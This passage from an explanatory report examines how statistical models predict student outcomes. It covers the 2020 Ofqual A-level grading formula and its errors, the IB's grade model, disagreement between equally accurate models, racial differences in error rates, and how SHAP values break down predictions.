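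For most schools, the best alternative to a background model is a student's own academic record. The best PISA models had an average R² of 0.30. At that accuracy, selecting the tenth of students with the highest predicted scores gives a gain of 96 points on a scale with an SD of 100. At an R² of 0.70, about what Sonkhanani and colleagues achieved with the previous semester's grades, the gain would be 147 points. The two studies predicted different outcomes, so the exact difference is only illustrative. But a school that already has recent marks and selects on background instead would probably admit weaker students on average and turn away more of the strongest ones.

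## The 2020 exam grades calculated by formula

On 13 August 2020, A-level students in England received grades calculated by a formula from their school's past results and their teachers' ranking of the class. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had designed the formula after the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual withdrew the grades four days later, after protests. When Ofqual tested the formula on the previous year's students, it gave only about 61 percent of them the right grade, even though it used the true order of the students in each school.

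The formula was a statistical standardisation, a procedure for bringing grades from different schools to a common standard. It was not machine learning, because no algorithm searched the data for patterns. A person could do most of the calculation for one school by hand. But like a score-prediction model, it used earlier students' results to infer what a particular student would have achieved.

### Why Ofqual did not simply use teachers' grades

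For each subject, Ofqual asked schools for the grade each student would most likely have got in the exam and for a ranking of the students from strongest to weakest. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains how it used this information.

The teachers' grades would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest available, from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent, and the share of grades at A or above from 25.2 to 37.7 percent. Nearly all the teachers whom Ofqual interviewed said they had based grades on how students would perform on a good day. The government had told Ofqual to keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years.

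Ofqual also worried about fairness between schools. It had no time to train teachers to a common standard, so students at a school that graded generously would have gained an advantage over equally good students at a strict one. It trusted teachers' rankings more than their grades, because people are better at comparing two students than at judging one student against an abstract grade. In the studies it reviewed, teachers' estimates correlated at 0.76 to 0.85 with the grades students later received.

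Ofqual and the exam boards tested 11 methods, including several regressions. In A-level biology, regressions on students' earlier results and their school's record explained 54 to 55 percent of the variance in marks, and more complicated curves added only about one percentage point. Ofqual chose a simpler method that was among the most accurate and that four exam boards could apply consistently to as many as 157 qualifications.

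### The formula step by step

For an A-level subject at one school, the method had six steps:

1. Take the grades that the school's students achieved in the subject from 2017 to 2019.
2. Build a national table of how earlier results relate to A-level grades. The table sorts students into ten equal groups by their average GCSE grade and gives the share of each group that reached each A-level grade. In Ofqual's example, 36.1 percent of students in the top group got an A*, compared with 0.5 percent in the fifth.
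3. Use the table to predict results for the school's past students, and then for this year's class.
4. Add the difference between the two predictions to the school's past results.
5. Hand out the resulting grades down the teachers' ranking.
6. Place all students in the country on a common scale and adjust the grade boundaries so that national results come out as intended. This moves only students close to a boundary.

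Step 4 is the core of the method. For each grade $k$:

$$P_k = c_k + r\,(q_k - p_k)$$

Here $c_k$ is the share of the school's past students who got grade $k$ or better, $p_k$ is the share the national table predicts for those past students, and $q_k$ is the share it predicts for this year's class. The weight $r$ is the proportion of students whose earlier results are known, among past students or this year's class, whichever is lower. If nobody's earlier results are known, the class gets the same distribution of grades as the school's past students.

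A student's own GCSE results therefore count only as part of the class's total. The teachers' grades don't count at all, except in small classes, where Ofqual thought that past results were too thin to rely on. It measured class size with an average that leans towards the smaller of two numbers, this year's entry $n$ and the total entry in the earlier years $N$:

$$h = \frac{2}{1/n + 1/N}$$

If $h$ was below 5, students got their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the formula alone decided how many students got each grade. In between, the two were blended, with more weight on the teachers' grades in smaller classes.

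### How a strong student loses the top grade

In this invented example, a school enters 20 students for A-level history. None of its 60 history students over the previous three years got an A*. This year's class did somewhat better at GCSE, partly because of Priya, whose results put her in the top tenth nationally. Her teachers rank her first and give her an A*. Because the school has GCSE results for everyone, $r$ is 1. The small-class exception does not apply because $h$ is 30.

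| | A* | A or better | B or better | C or better | D or better | E or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School's past results | 0% | 10% | 35% | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| National table, past students | 1% | 9% | 31% | 65% | 87% | 96% |
| National table, this year's class | 3% | 13% | 37% | 70% | 89% | 97% |
| Prediction for this year | 2% | 14% | 41% | 75% | 92% | 96% |
| Students out of 20 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 15.0 | 18.4 | 19.2 |
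| Rounded | 0 | 3 | 8 | 15 | 18 | 19 |

The first three students in the ranking get an A, the next five a B, the next seven a C, the next three a D and the 19th an E. The last student gets a U, a failing grade, because 5 percent of the school's past students failed.

Priya gets an A, because the class receives an A* only if the predicted number of A*s is at least 0.5. If history followed the table in Ofqual's example, her GCSE results would add only 0.36, since 36 percent of students with similar results get an A*. At a school with no recent A*s, one outstanding student therefore can't get an A* through her own results alone, however large the class. She also needs classmates who are stronger than the students of earlier years, or a favourable shift in the national boundaries.

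If 10 percent of the school's past students had got an A*, the prediction for the same class would have been 12 percent, or 2.4 students, and Priya would have got an A*. She would also have kept the A* her teachers gave her if the school had entered 3 students this year and 9 in the earlier years, because $h$ would then have been 4.5.

The ranking does not help Priya either, because it puts her first without showing how far ahead she is of the student in second place.

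### How often the formula was right

Ofqual tested the formula by using data from earlier years to calculate grades for 2019, when students had sat real exams. These are the results for some of the 55 A-level subjects it tested:

| Subject | Students | Exact grade | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 47,044 | 67.9% | 98.6% |
| Biology | 63,580 | 65.0% | 98.1% |
| English language and literature | 7,425 | 64.1% | 98.0% |
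| Mathematics | 83,898 | 60.6% | 96.1% |
| Physics | 36,025 | 58.5% | 95.5% |
| French | 7,589 | 49.7% | 91.7% |
| Music | 5,056 | 47.0% | 91.9% |
| German | 2,857 | 42.1% | 87.0% |
| Italian | 799 | 26.7% | 75.0% |

The formula gave the exact grade in 61 percent of cases across all 55 subjects, when subjects are weighted by their number of students. About 287,000 of the 733,000 grades would have been wrong. In mathematics alone, about 3,300 students would have received a grade at least two grades above or below the one they achieved.

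Ofqual's summary emphasised the more flattering measure, the share of grades that were right to within one grade. This share was more than 90 percent in 51 of the 55 subjects, excluding schools with fewer than 10 students in the subject. But A levels have only seven possible results, including a fail. Giving every student in 2019 a B would have been exactly right for 26 percent and within one grade for 68 percent. An error of one grade can also matter a great deal, because university offers usually specify the grades an applicant needs.

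The tests were also easier than the real task in 2020. Ofqual had no teacher rankings for 2019, so it ranked the students in each school by their actual exam marks. The errors in the table therefore come almost entirely from predicting the wrong number of each grade for a school. In 2020 Ofqual had to use teachers' rankings, which contain errors of their own.

This also undermines Ofqual's claim, based on the marking research described earlier, that the formula was about as accurate as ordinary marking. In English language and literature, the formula's 64 percent is higher than the 52 percent for ordinary marking, but the test ranked students by the same marks the formula was meant to predict, including any luck in the marking. In mathematics, where examiners nearly always agree, the formula was right for only 61 percent.

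The tests may have understated the formula's accuracy because they left out the small-class exception, which matters most in subjects such as Italian. The exception's effect on accuracy depends on how well teachers judged those classes, and Ofqual had no data on that.

Schools' actual GCSE English language results also changed more between 2018 and 2019 than the formula predicted. This is the shrinkage described earlier, at the level of schools. A method that relies on past averages will underrate schools that are improving quickly and overrate those in decline.

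### Whose grades fell

The formula lowered 39.1 percent of teachers' A-level grades, or about 281,000, and raised 2.2 percent. Most of the cuts were by one grade, but about 25,000 were by two or more. The teachers' grades were too high on average, so a cut was not necessarily a mistake, but nobody could tell which cuts were justified.

Results still rose slightly overall, but by different amounts in different types of school:

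| Type of school | A or above, 2019 | A or above, 2020 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

The small-class exception probably explains much of this pattern. In Latin, 72 percent of schools had classes small enough to receive their teachers' grades, and the share of A*s was 19.2 percentage points above the national prediction. In mathematics, only 9 percent of schools did, and the share was 0.2 points above the prediction. Private schools tend to have small A-level classes and to teach subjects such as Latin, while colleges often teach large groups.

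The private schools' gain looks less exceptional in relative terms. The share of top grades rose by about a tenth at both private schools and comprehensives. The colleges stand out more, because their share hardly changed.

Ofqual found no sign that the formula had widened the gap between rich and poor students. The share of grades at A or above rose from 20.0 to 21.0 percent among the third of students from the most deprived neighbourhoods, and from 27.6 to 28.3 percent among the least deprived third. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) also shows that, compared with the teachers' grades, the formula lowered results more for better-off students at A and A*, but more for poorer students at lower grades.

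These averages cover large groups, so they can't show whether the formula treated individual students well. Priya's case would barely affect such a comparison. If a strong student at a weak school loses an A and a classmate gets one they would not have earned in the exam, the average for poorer students stays the same.

### The withdrawal and Ofqual's defence

Students protested outside the Department for Education in London. On 17 August, Ofqual decided to award the teachers' grades instead (notice on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre*, 2020). Students whose calculated grade was higher kept it (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). The share of A-level grades at A or above rose to 38.1 percent (*Highlights from research on the progression of Key Stage 4 and 5*).

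Ofqual had a serious case for the formula. Universities and employers rely on grades meaning roughly the same from year to year, and the formula would have preserved that. Under it, 19.5 percent of students with three A levels got AAA or better, compared with 17.9 percent in 2019 and 19.8 percent in 2017. Ofqual also argued that the formula's errors were unbiased, so they would not systematically favour schools that had graded generously. With teachers' grades, a student whose teachers had followed the guidance strictly could lose a university place to one whose teachers had not, and withdrawing the formula brought that problem back.

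But stable national results are compatible with almost any amount of error for individuals. If Ofqual had handed out the 2019 grades at random, the national figures would have been perfectly stable, and only 19 percent of students would have received the right grade. Ranking students helps, but less than one might expect. Suppose the national spread of grades is exactly right and students receive them in an order that has a correlation of 0.8 with their true performance, about the level Ofqual cited for teachers' estimates. If performance follows a bell curve, only about 40 percent get the right grade. (This is not an estimate of the formula's accuracy, since teachers ranked students only within their own school.)

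A lack of bias across all students also does not help a student whose grade is one too low, because another student's inflated grade does not make up for it. Ofqual offered disappointed students exams in the autumn, but these would have been too late for many university places that year.

### The International Baccalaureate and the Norwegian objection

The International Baccalaureate (IB), which offers a diploma to students in many countries, also cancelled its exams and calculated grades instead. According to Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities*, the IB's model combined students' coursework, their teachers' predicted grades and a "school context" factor based on the school's earlier predictions and past coursework results. The same factor applied to everyone taking a subject at the school.

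The IB had more evidence about each student than Ofqual did, because coursework is the student's own work. But the school factor raised the same difficulty. Privacy International describes exceptional students at schools with poor records who lost university places they had expected to get. The IB replied, much as Ofqual did, that average scores were in line with previous years. Outsiders could examine Ofqual's model, but the IB declined to publish its own, so they couldn't test its accuracy.

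O'Hare and Amparbeng, in *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures*, report that Norway's data protection authority issued a draft decision on 8 August 2020 ordering the IB to redo its grades. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020), the authority objected that the grades relied on "school context" and "historical data". A more accurate model would not have resolved this objection, because it would still have graded students partly on what other people had done. The IB had until 21 August to respond. By 17 August, according to Information Rights and Wrongs' *Ofqual and the International Baccalaureate* (2020), the IB had adjusted its results and promised that nobody's grade would go down.

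### Official reviews and later research

The day after the A-level results came out, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) asked the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, to review the models used to award grades. The regulator had agreed by 18 August. AOL's *Statistical models used to award exam results to be reviewed* (2020) quotes Sharon Witherspoon, a vice-president of the society, as saying that a lack of transparency had distressed thousands of students and threatened public trust in statistics.

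The Office for Statistics Regulation's resulting review, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, covered all four UK countries. Their regulators had used broadly similar methods, combining teachers' grades and rankings with earlier results. In its summary, *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models*, the office also worried that public bodies would now avoid useful models for fear of a backlash.

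Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (2021) found that withdrawing the calculated grades raised at least one grade for more than two-thirds of A-level candidates. For 10 percent, the calculated grades had been at least three grades below the teachers' grades. That figure presumably adds up the gaps across a student's subjects, since the formula lowered only 0.2 percent of individual grades by three or more.

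Some groups of students were slightly more likely than others to have a gap of three grades. ADR UK's *Evaluation of centre assessment grades and grading gaps in summer 2020* reports that these differences disappeared after the researchers allowed for students' schools and subjects. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the formula relied mainly on the school's record. Allowing for the school therefore removes from the comparison any disadvantage students suffered from attending a school with poor past results.

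Research led by Konstantina Maragkou, described in the University of Cambridge's *Pandemic grade inflation strengthened university prospects*, found that the teachers' grades that replaced the formula increased the advantages of private-school students but also got some disadvantaged students onto highly selective courses that they would normally have missed. Maragkou suggests following these students through university. Their results there could give some indication of whether the formula's lower grades for them were accurate. The formula's predictions can't be checked directly because the exams never took place.

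## How errors differ between models and between groups of students

Two models can explain the same share of the variance in scores and still make different predictions for individual students. When researchers applied six models of similar accuracy to Virginia's community colleges, half of the students in one model's highest-risk tenth fell into a different tenth under another. Errors also differ between groups of students. In a national American sample, a model wrongly predicted failure for 19 percent of the Black students who earned a degree, compared with 12 percent of the White students who did.

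### Equal accuracy, different predictions

R² depends on the sum of the squared errors, and different sets of errors can give the same sum. This table adds a second model to the earlier example of five invented students.

| Student | Actual score | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 400 | 500 | 440 |
| Ben | 450 | 480 | 480 |
| Chloe | 500 | 440 | 560 |
| Dev | 550 | 520 | 520 |
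| Ema | 600 | 560 | 500 |

The two models' predictions for Chloe are 120 points apart, even though both models have an R² of 0.32 and a correlation of 0.57, and both are off by 52 points on average. A programme with three places would turn her away if it used the first model and rank her top if it used the second.

Real models trained on the same data usually disagree less than this. Take two well-calibrated models with an R² of one third, on a scale with an SD of 100. Each model's predictions have an SD of 58 points, and the gap between the two predictions for one student depends on the correlation $r$ between them:

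$$\text{SD of the gap} = 58 \times \sqrt{2(1 - r)}$$

If $r$ is 0.9, the SD of the gap is 26 points, and the gap is more than about 50 points for one student in 20. If a school used one model to pick its top tenth of students and then switched to the other, 31 of every 100 students it had picked would lose their places.

A gap of 26 points between the two models' predictions is small compared with the residual SD of 82, because both models lack the same facts about the student and so make many of the same mistakes. Agreement between the models is therefore weak evidence that a prediction is right. Averaging the two predictions would make the result depend less on the choice of model, but it would raise R² only to 0.35 and narrow the 95 percent interval only from ±160 to ±158 points.

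### Six models for Virginia's community colleges

*Bringing Transparency to Predictive Analytics*, by Bird, Castleman and colleagues, compares six models that predict whether a community college student will graduate within six years. The researchers' summary in Education Next, *Big Data on Campus*, describes records of 331,254 Virginia students who first enrolled between 2007 and 2012. About 34 percent of them graduated within six years.

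Three of the models were conventional: linear regression, logistic regression (which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome) and a survival model (which predicts how long until an event happens). The others were a random forest, a neural network that processes records in sequence, and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another as CatBoost does.

The researchers measured accuracy with the c-statistic, the chance that a randomly chosen graduate has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen non-graduate. The c-statistic ranged only from 0.88 for linear regression to 0.90 for XGBoost. At a college with 33,000 students, linear regression would predict correctly for 82 percent of students, and XGBoost would predict correctly for 681 more. Better data improved accuracy more than a better algorithm did. With basic inputs and students' full enrolment histories, linear regression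 had a c-statistic of just 0.76.

Individual students' positions were much less stable:

- Of the students in the highest-risk tenth under linear regression, 86 percent were also in that tenth under logistic regression.
- Only 60 percent of those at high risk under linear regression were also at high risk under XGBoost.
- Half of the random forest's highest-risk tenth fell into a different tenth under the neural network.
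- In the third-riskiest tenth, every pair of models agreed on fewer than 70 percent of students.

These figures count any move to another tenth, so many students may have moved only to a neighboring one. Even so, if the college of 33,000 could help only the 3,300 students with the highest predicted risk, switching from the random forest to the neural network would replace about half of those students.

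### Why so many models fit equally well

Researchers call this kind of disagreement predictive multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. According to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), the statistician Leo Breiman brought the term into the field in 2001. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines a Rashomon set as all the models whose error is close to that of a satisfactory reference model $f_0$. In symbols, a model $f$ qualifies if:

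$$\text{error}(f) \le \text{error}(f_0) + \varepsilon$$

The analyst chooses the tolerance ε. A larger tolerance admits more models and so leaves more room for disagreement.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that sets of similarly accurate models are common when outcomes are noisy, as in predicting who will reoffend. Test scores predicted from questionnaires are noisy in the same way. Models can differ even when nobody deliberately chose between them, because training involves random steps such as shuffling the examples. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) varied these steps and found that, in one data set, models of similar accuracy gave conflicting predictions for up to about 50 percent of cases. For images of clothing, the figure was typically below 20 percent.

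Similar overall results can hide disagreements between models about individual students. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field experiment in which admissions officers at a selective college saw a score from one of two models, chosen at random. Applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in, and this relationship was similar for both models, although the models differed about individual applicants.

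A rejected student could reasonably ask why the school used this model and not an equally accurate one that would have admitted them. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas, who call this a "crisis of justifiability". A school can at least retrain its model on different samples of past students to see whose result changes. It may not need many models. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small set could closely match estimates from about two million models if those in the set differed in both their training data and their settings.

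### Changes over time

Retraining a model every year can change a student's prediction even when nothing about the student has changed. New information about the student also changes the prediction, usually making it more accurate. Glandorf, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction*, studied 33,133 students who entered the University of California, Irvine, between 2011 and 2016. Their random forest had a c-statistic of 0.83 for predicting dropout after the first year and 0.91 after the second. College grades soon became more useful predictors than school results or family background.

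That study compares stages of a student's time at college, so it doesn't show how quickly a model goes out of date between one entering class and the next. How much worse its predictions became would depend on what had changed. If a new exam were harder and everyone scored 20 points lower, a model's R² would fall from 0.33 to 0.29, but it would rank students as well as before. The ranking would get worse too if an input stopped predicting scores, as owning a computer might if schools gave one to every student.

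### An American model in 65 countries

Moving a model to another country can change both the scores and the meaning of the inputs. In *On the limits of algorithmic prediction across the globe*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) trained a random forest on 5,712 American students from PISA 2015 to identify the top tenth in science, using 165 facts about students, their families and their schools. They then applied the model to 65 countries.

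They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of students in the top tenth whom the model identified and the share of other students whom it correctly left out. A model that put nobody in the top tenth would be right for 90 percent of students, but its balanced accuracy would be 50 percent, the same as chance.

The American model's balanced accuracy was 71.6 percent in the United States and 74 percent in Sweden, but it averaged 60.2 percent across all the countries. In Indonesia, Vietnam and Moldova it did no better than chance. Accuracy correlated at 0.86 with the Human Development Index, the United Nations' combined measure of income, health and education.

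Models trained on each country's own data did better than the model trained on American data, and their accuracy was unrelated to the country's level of development, so achievement was not inherently harder to predict in poorer countries. One reason the American model did worse abroad is that the predictors of achievement differed between countries. In less developed countries, personal ambition and enjoyment of science were weaker predictors, and whether students ate dinner was a stronger one.

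Li and colleagues also filled in missing answers with American medians, as a country without its own data might have to do, and this may have reduced accuracy somewhat. The pattern also appeared in a measure that depends only on how the model ranks students, so a badly placed cut-off can't fully explain it.

### How group averages lead to unequal errors

A single model can also make different errors for different groups within one country. In the earlier example of two equally sized groups averaging 530 and 470, a model with an R² of one third pulled each prediction towards the average of the student's own group. A student from the lower-scoring group who scored 700 therefore got a prediction 44 points below that of a student from the higher-scoring group who also scored 700.

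The same thing happens at less exceptional scores. Suppose a school uses this model to predict who will score at least 500. A false negative is a student who reaches 500 after the model predicted a lower score. A false positive is a student who falls short after the model predicted 500 or more. For 1,000 students in each group, and bell-shaped scores, the results are:

| | Group averaging 530 | Group averaging 470 |
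|---|---|---|
| Students who score at least 500 | 623 | 377 |
| False negatives among them | 99 (16%) | 204 (54%) |
| Students who score below 500 | 377 | 623 |
| False positives among them | 204 (54%) | 99 (16%) |

The model predicts failure for more than half of the students in the lower group who succeed, compared with about one in six in the higher group. It is still perfectly calibrated for both groups. For example, students with a predicted score of 520 average 520 in each group.

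### College-success predictions by race

Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in real data in *Inside the Black Box*. They used a national survey that followed American students who were in tenth grade in 2002. They tried to predict which of the students who attended a four-year college would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of their expected high-school graduation. The 27 inputs included race, family background, school grades and facts about the school. They tested four kinds of model on 30 random splits of the data, and the models were right for 77 percent of students on average.

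These are the results for the random forest. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Group | Earned a degree | False negatives | False positives | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 73% | 6% | 73% | 76% |
| White | 72% | 12% | 65% | 73% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 21% | 28% | 76% |
| Black | 56% | 19% | 33% | 75% |

Black students who earned a degree were about 1.6 times as likely as White graduates to have been predicted to fail. White students who did not earn a degree were about twice as likely as Black non-graduates to have been predicted to succeed.

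These figures suggest that the model was right about as often for each group but made different kinds of mistakes, although Gándara and colleagues describe the models as less accurate for Black and Hispanic students. A college that used the model for admissions would turn away more of the Black applicants who would have graduated. If the college used it to offer help instead, the same errors would direct more help to Black students, including some who didn't need it.

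The researchers also tried four ways of correcting the differences. None of them eliminated the gaps.

- **Reweighting** gives more weight in training to successful students from disadvantaged groups. It made little difference.
- **Disparate impact removal** changes the other inputs so that they reveal less about a student's race. It narrowed the gaps, especially for Black students.
- **Exponentiated gradient reduction** builds a fairness requirement into the training. It was the most effective overall.
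- **A meta-fair classifier** also adjusts for fairness during training. It narrowed the gaps in error rates for Black and Hispanic students but not the gap in how often the model predicted success, and its results varied more between splits.

Most of these corrections lowered accuracy by only 1 or 2 percentage points. The meta-fair classifier raised it by 10 to 17 points. This is surprising because adding a fairness requirement normally lowers accuracy, so the result needs checking before a college relies on it.

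### Why the fairness measures conflict

Equal error rates and equal calibration both sound like reasonable requirements, but a model can't usually meet both. Suppose a model gives each student a probability of graduating and is calibrated within each group. The average probability in a group then equals $p$, the share of the group that graduates. If $x$ is the average probability for students who graduate and $y$ is the average for those who don't:

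$$p = p\,x + (1 - p)\,y \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{y}{1-x}$$

Two groups with the same $x$ and the same $y$ must also have the same $p$, unless the model is perfect and gives every graduate a probability of 1 and everyone else 0.

In Gándara and colleagues' data, 72 percent of White students and 56 percent of Black students earned a degree. If a calibrated model gave the graduates in both groups an average probability of 80 percent, its average for non-graduates would have to be 51 percent for White students and 25 percent for Black students. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016 that when groups have different outcome rates, a calibrated model cannot match both averages across the groups unless it predicts perfectly.

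The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?* (Bird, Castleman and Song, 2023) examined two more models for Virginia's community colleges, one predicting whether students would pass a course with at least a C and one predicting whether they would complete a degree or certificate. Judged by error rates, the course model looked too pessimistic about Black students. Of the students who went on to fail or withdraw, it flagged 52 percent of White students and a share about 15 percent higher among Black students.

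Judged by calibration, the model's predictions for Black students were too high. Among students in the bottom 30 percent of predictions, 47.2 percent of Black students and 53.8 percent of White students passed. Black students also passed less often than White students with nearly identical predictions, so some Black students would miss out on help that went to White students at lower risk.

Bird and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by swapping students on and off the list until the Black and White students on it had equal success rates. If colleges helped the bottom tenth, the swaps would raise the share of Black students getting help from 14.1 to 17.3 percent. This estimate may overstate the problem, because if Black students have lower predictions within the bottom tenth, even a perfectly calibrated model would leave them with a lower success rate there.

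### What happens when race or income is left out

A model that leaves out race or income can still use information about them carried by other inputs. Brookings' *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* gives school district and neighbourhood as examples of inputs that may be correlated with race. In the six-model Virginia study, removing demographic inputs left accuracy almost unchanged. Black students' grades averaged 2.13 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.63 for other students, so a model that used grades still tended to rank Black students as higher risk.

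Leaving group membership out of a model can also make its predictions worse calibrated within each group. Suppose a model predicts scores in the two groups averaging 530 and 470 using only one earlier test. The earlier test has the same averages and spread as the later one and a correlation of 0.577 with it, so R² is again one third. The average prediction is 517 for the higher group, which is 13 points too low, and 483 for the lower group, which is 13 points too high.

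Leaving out group membership helps high achievers from the lower group. Among students who score 700, the average prediction is 570 for the higher group and 554 for the lower, a gap of 16 points, compared with 44 in the earlier model that used group membership. Adding group membership to the earlier test would correct the group averages but raise R² only from 0.33 to 0.35. The change would matter a great deal for particular students but have little effect on overall accuracy.

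Evidence is mixed on whether to include race as a predictor. In Bird and colleagues' course model, including it narrowed the calibration gap between Black and White students without a meaningful loss of accuracy. In their degree model, including race slightly widened the gap, and fitting separate models for each race generally widened it further. The gap was more than twice as large among first-time students, who had no college record, as among returning students, which suggests that the amount of information about each student also affected calibration.

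*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) reports a simulation of college admissions in which including race helped Black applicants. It compared three models, each set so that 14 percent of admitted students had a college grade average below 2.75. Black students made up 7 percent of those admitted with a model that ignored race, 11 percent with one that first equalised the groups' average inputs, and 19 percent with one that used race. The model that ignored race put some Black applicants in a high-risk group when they were among those at lowest risk. The simulation shows that ignoring race is not always the fairer choice, but it can't show how applicants or admissions officers would respond.

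### Testing the claim that a model has no concerning bias

Liu and Dai checked their PISA models for bias by plotting the residuals by characteristics such as gender and country. They found that the errors were roughly symmetric and not obviously worse for any demographic group, and reported that "no concerning biases were observed".

This is weak evidence. Gender and country were both inputs, so a reasonable model should get each group's average about right. Symmetric errors can also hide large differences in false-negative rates. In the example with averages of 530 and 470, the residuals average zero and have the same spread in both groups, but the false-negative rates are 16 and 54 percent. Liu and Dai found that CatBoost underpredicted the highest scorers, and that socioeconomic status was the strongest predictor in almost every country. CatBoost may therefore have underpredicted high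 achievers from poor families the most.

To show that the models' errors are similar across groups, the researchers would need to report results on held-out students by family background as well as by gender and country. For each group, they should report the average residual at each predicted score level, the size of the errors, and how often a 95 percent interval contains the actual score. They should also report false-negative and false-positive rates at the cut-off a school would use, and whether these rates change when the model is retrained.

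Even a large study may have too few students for some of these comparisons. The data included about 5,600 students from Finland, so about 1,700 were in the test group, and about 420 of those came from the poorest quarter of families. If 4 percent of them scored in the country's top tenth, the false-negative rate for high achievers from poor families would be calculated from about 17 students. An estimate of 63 percent would then have a margin of error of about 23 percentage points. Pooling all ten countries would provide about 200 such students and reduce the margin to about 7 points, but it could hide a problem in any one country.

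## What a model can tell policymakers about risk factors and group averages

Policymakers mostly work with averages, which a model can predict much more precisely than it can predict one student's score. A model that is too weak to rank students can therefore still show policymakers where low scores are likely. It can also identify characteristics associated with low scores, but finding out whether changing one of them would raise scores requires a trial or a natural experiment.

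### How precise a group average is

The margin of about 5 points given earlier for the average of 1,000 students is 1.96 times the standard error, which is the typical error in an average:

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{82}{\sqrt{1{,}000}} \approx 2.6$$

This assumes independent residuals, which students who share a school and its teachers don't have. If $c$ is the correlation between the residuals of two students at the same school, and the group consists of $k$ schools with $m$ students each:

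$$\text{standard error} = \frac{82}{\sqrt{km}} \times \sqrt{1 + (m-1)\,c}$$

For 40 schools of 25 students and a within-school correlation of 0.1, the standard error is 4.8 points. These 1,000 students provide about as much information as 294 unrelated ones. Adding more students from the same 40 schools would help little, because the standard error can't fall below 4.1 points. With 200 schools of five students, the standard error would be 3.1 points.

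A ministry comparing two districts has to allow for the error in both averages. If each district has 40 such schools, the average predictions need to differ by about 13 points before the ministry can be 95 percent confident that the actual averages differ.

Larger groups don't remove a bias that the whole group shares. In the earlier example of two groups averaging 530 and 470, a model that left out group membership predicted 13 points too low for one group and 13 too high for the other. The typical error in a group's average combines this bias with the standard error:

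$$\text{typical error} = \sqrt{\text{standard error}^2 + \text{bias}^2}$$

With 1,000 unrelated students this comes to 13.3 points, and with 100,000 it is still 13.0. The only way to find such a bias is to test some of the group's students. A sample of about 400 unrelated students would usually be enough to detect a bias of 13 points.

### How SHAP values break down a prediction

To find out which characteristics a model relies on, researchers measure how much each input contributes to its predictions. This is easy in linear regression, where each input has a fixed weight. In a model built from decision trees, the contribution of one input depends on the values of the others. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, handles this by dividing credit for a prediction among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

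Liu and Dai illustrate SHAP with a hypothetical student whose low socioeconomic status takes 20 points off the predicted score, while time spent learning mathematics adds 15. An invented model with only these two inputs shows where such numbers could come from:

1. Start from the average prediction for all students, 500 points.
2. Add the student's socioeconomic status. The prediction falls to 475.
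3. Add the student's learning time. The prediction rises to 495.
4. Start again from 500 and add the inputs in the opposite order. Learning time raises the prediction to 510, and socioeconomic status lowers it to 495.
5. Average each input's contribution over the two orders.

| Order | Socioeconomic status | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status first | −25 | +20 |
| Learning time first | −15 | +10 |
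| Average (SHAP value) | −20 | +15 |

The order matters because, in this model, learning time makes more difference to the prediction for poorer students. The SHAP values always add up to the gap between the student's prediction and the average prediction, here −5 points. For $n$ inputs, the SHAP value of input $j$ is:

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{all orders}} (\text{prediction after adding } j - \text{prediction before adding } j)$$

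Liu and Dai's 24 inputs can be added in about 6 × 10²³ orders, so software takes shortcuts or samples orders at random. For inputs not yet added, the software typically averages the model's predictions over other students' values for those inputs.

Researchers rank the inputs for a whole country by averaging each input's absolute SHAP values across students. Another common measure, for tree-based models, is the total drop in the model's error from dividing students by that input. Liu and Dai used SHAP values and the models' own importance measures.

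SHAP values explain the prediction, which may be far from the student's actual score. If the student in the example scored 420, the two SHAP values would account for the 5 points between 500 and 495 but not for the 75 points between 495 and 420. The −20 means that the model predicts 20 points less because of the student's socioeconomic status, not that poverty lowered the student's score by 20 points.

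### What the PISA models relied on

In Liu and Dai's models, the three most important inputs in nearly every country were socioeconomic status, effort on the PISA test and weekly time spent learning mathematics. Learning time was especially important in South Korea, Taiwan and Japan, where study hours varied widely. It was less important in Finland and the United States. Books at home ranked high in Argentina and Chile, and classroom discipline ranked high in Japan and Hungary. Students' views of how competitive or cooperative their classmates were mattered little in most countries.

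Liu and Dai describe the questions about discipline and clear goals as questions about mathematics lessons. But reading was the main subject of PISA in 2018, and the OECD's questionnaire asked about lessons in the language of instruction. The answers are therefore weak evidence about how mathematics teachers should teach, though they may still help to predict mathematics scores, perhaps because schools with orderly language lessons tend to have orderly mathematics lessons too.

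### Why an important input may be a poor target for policy

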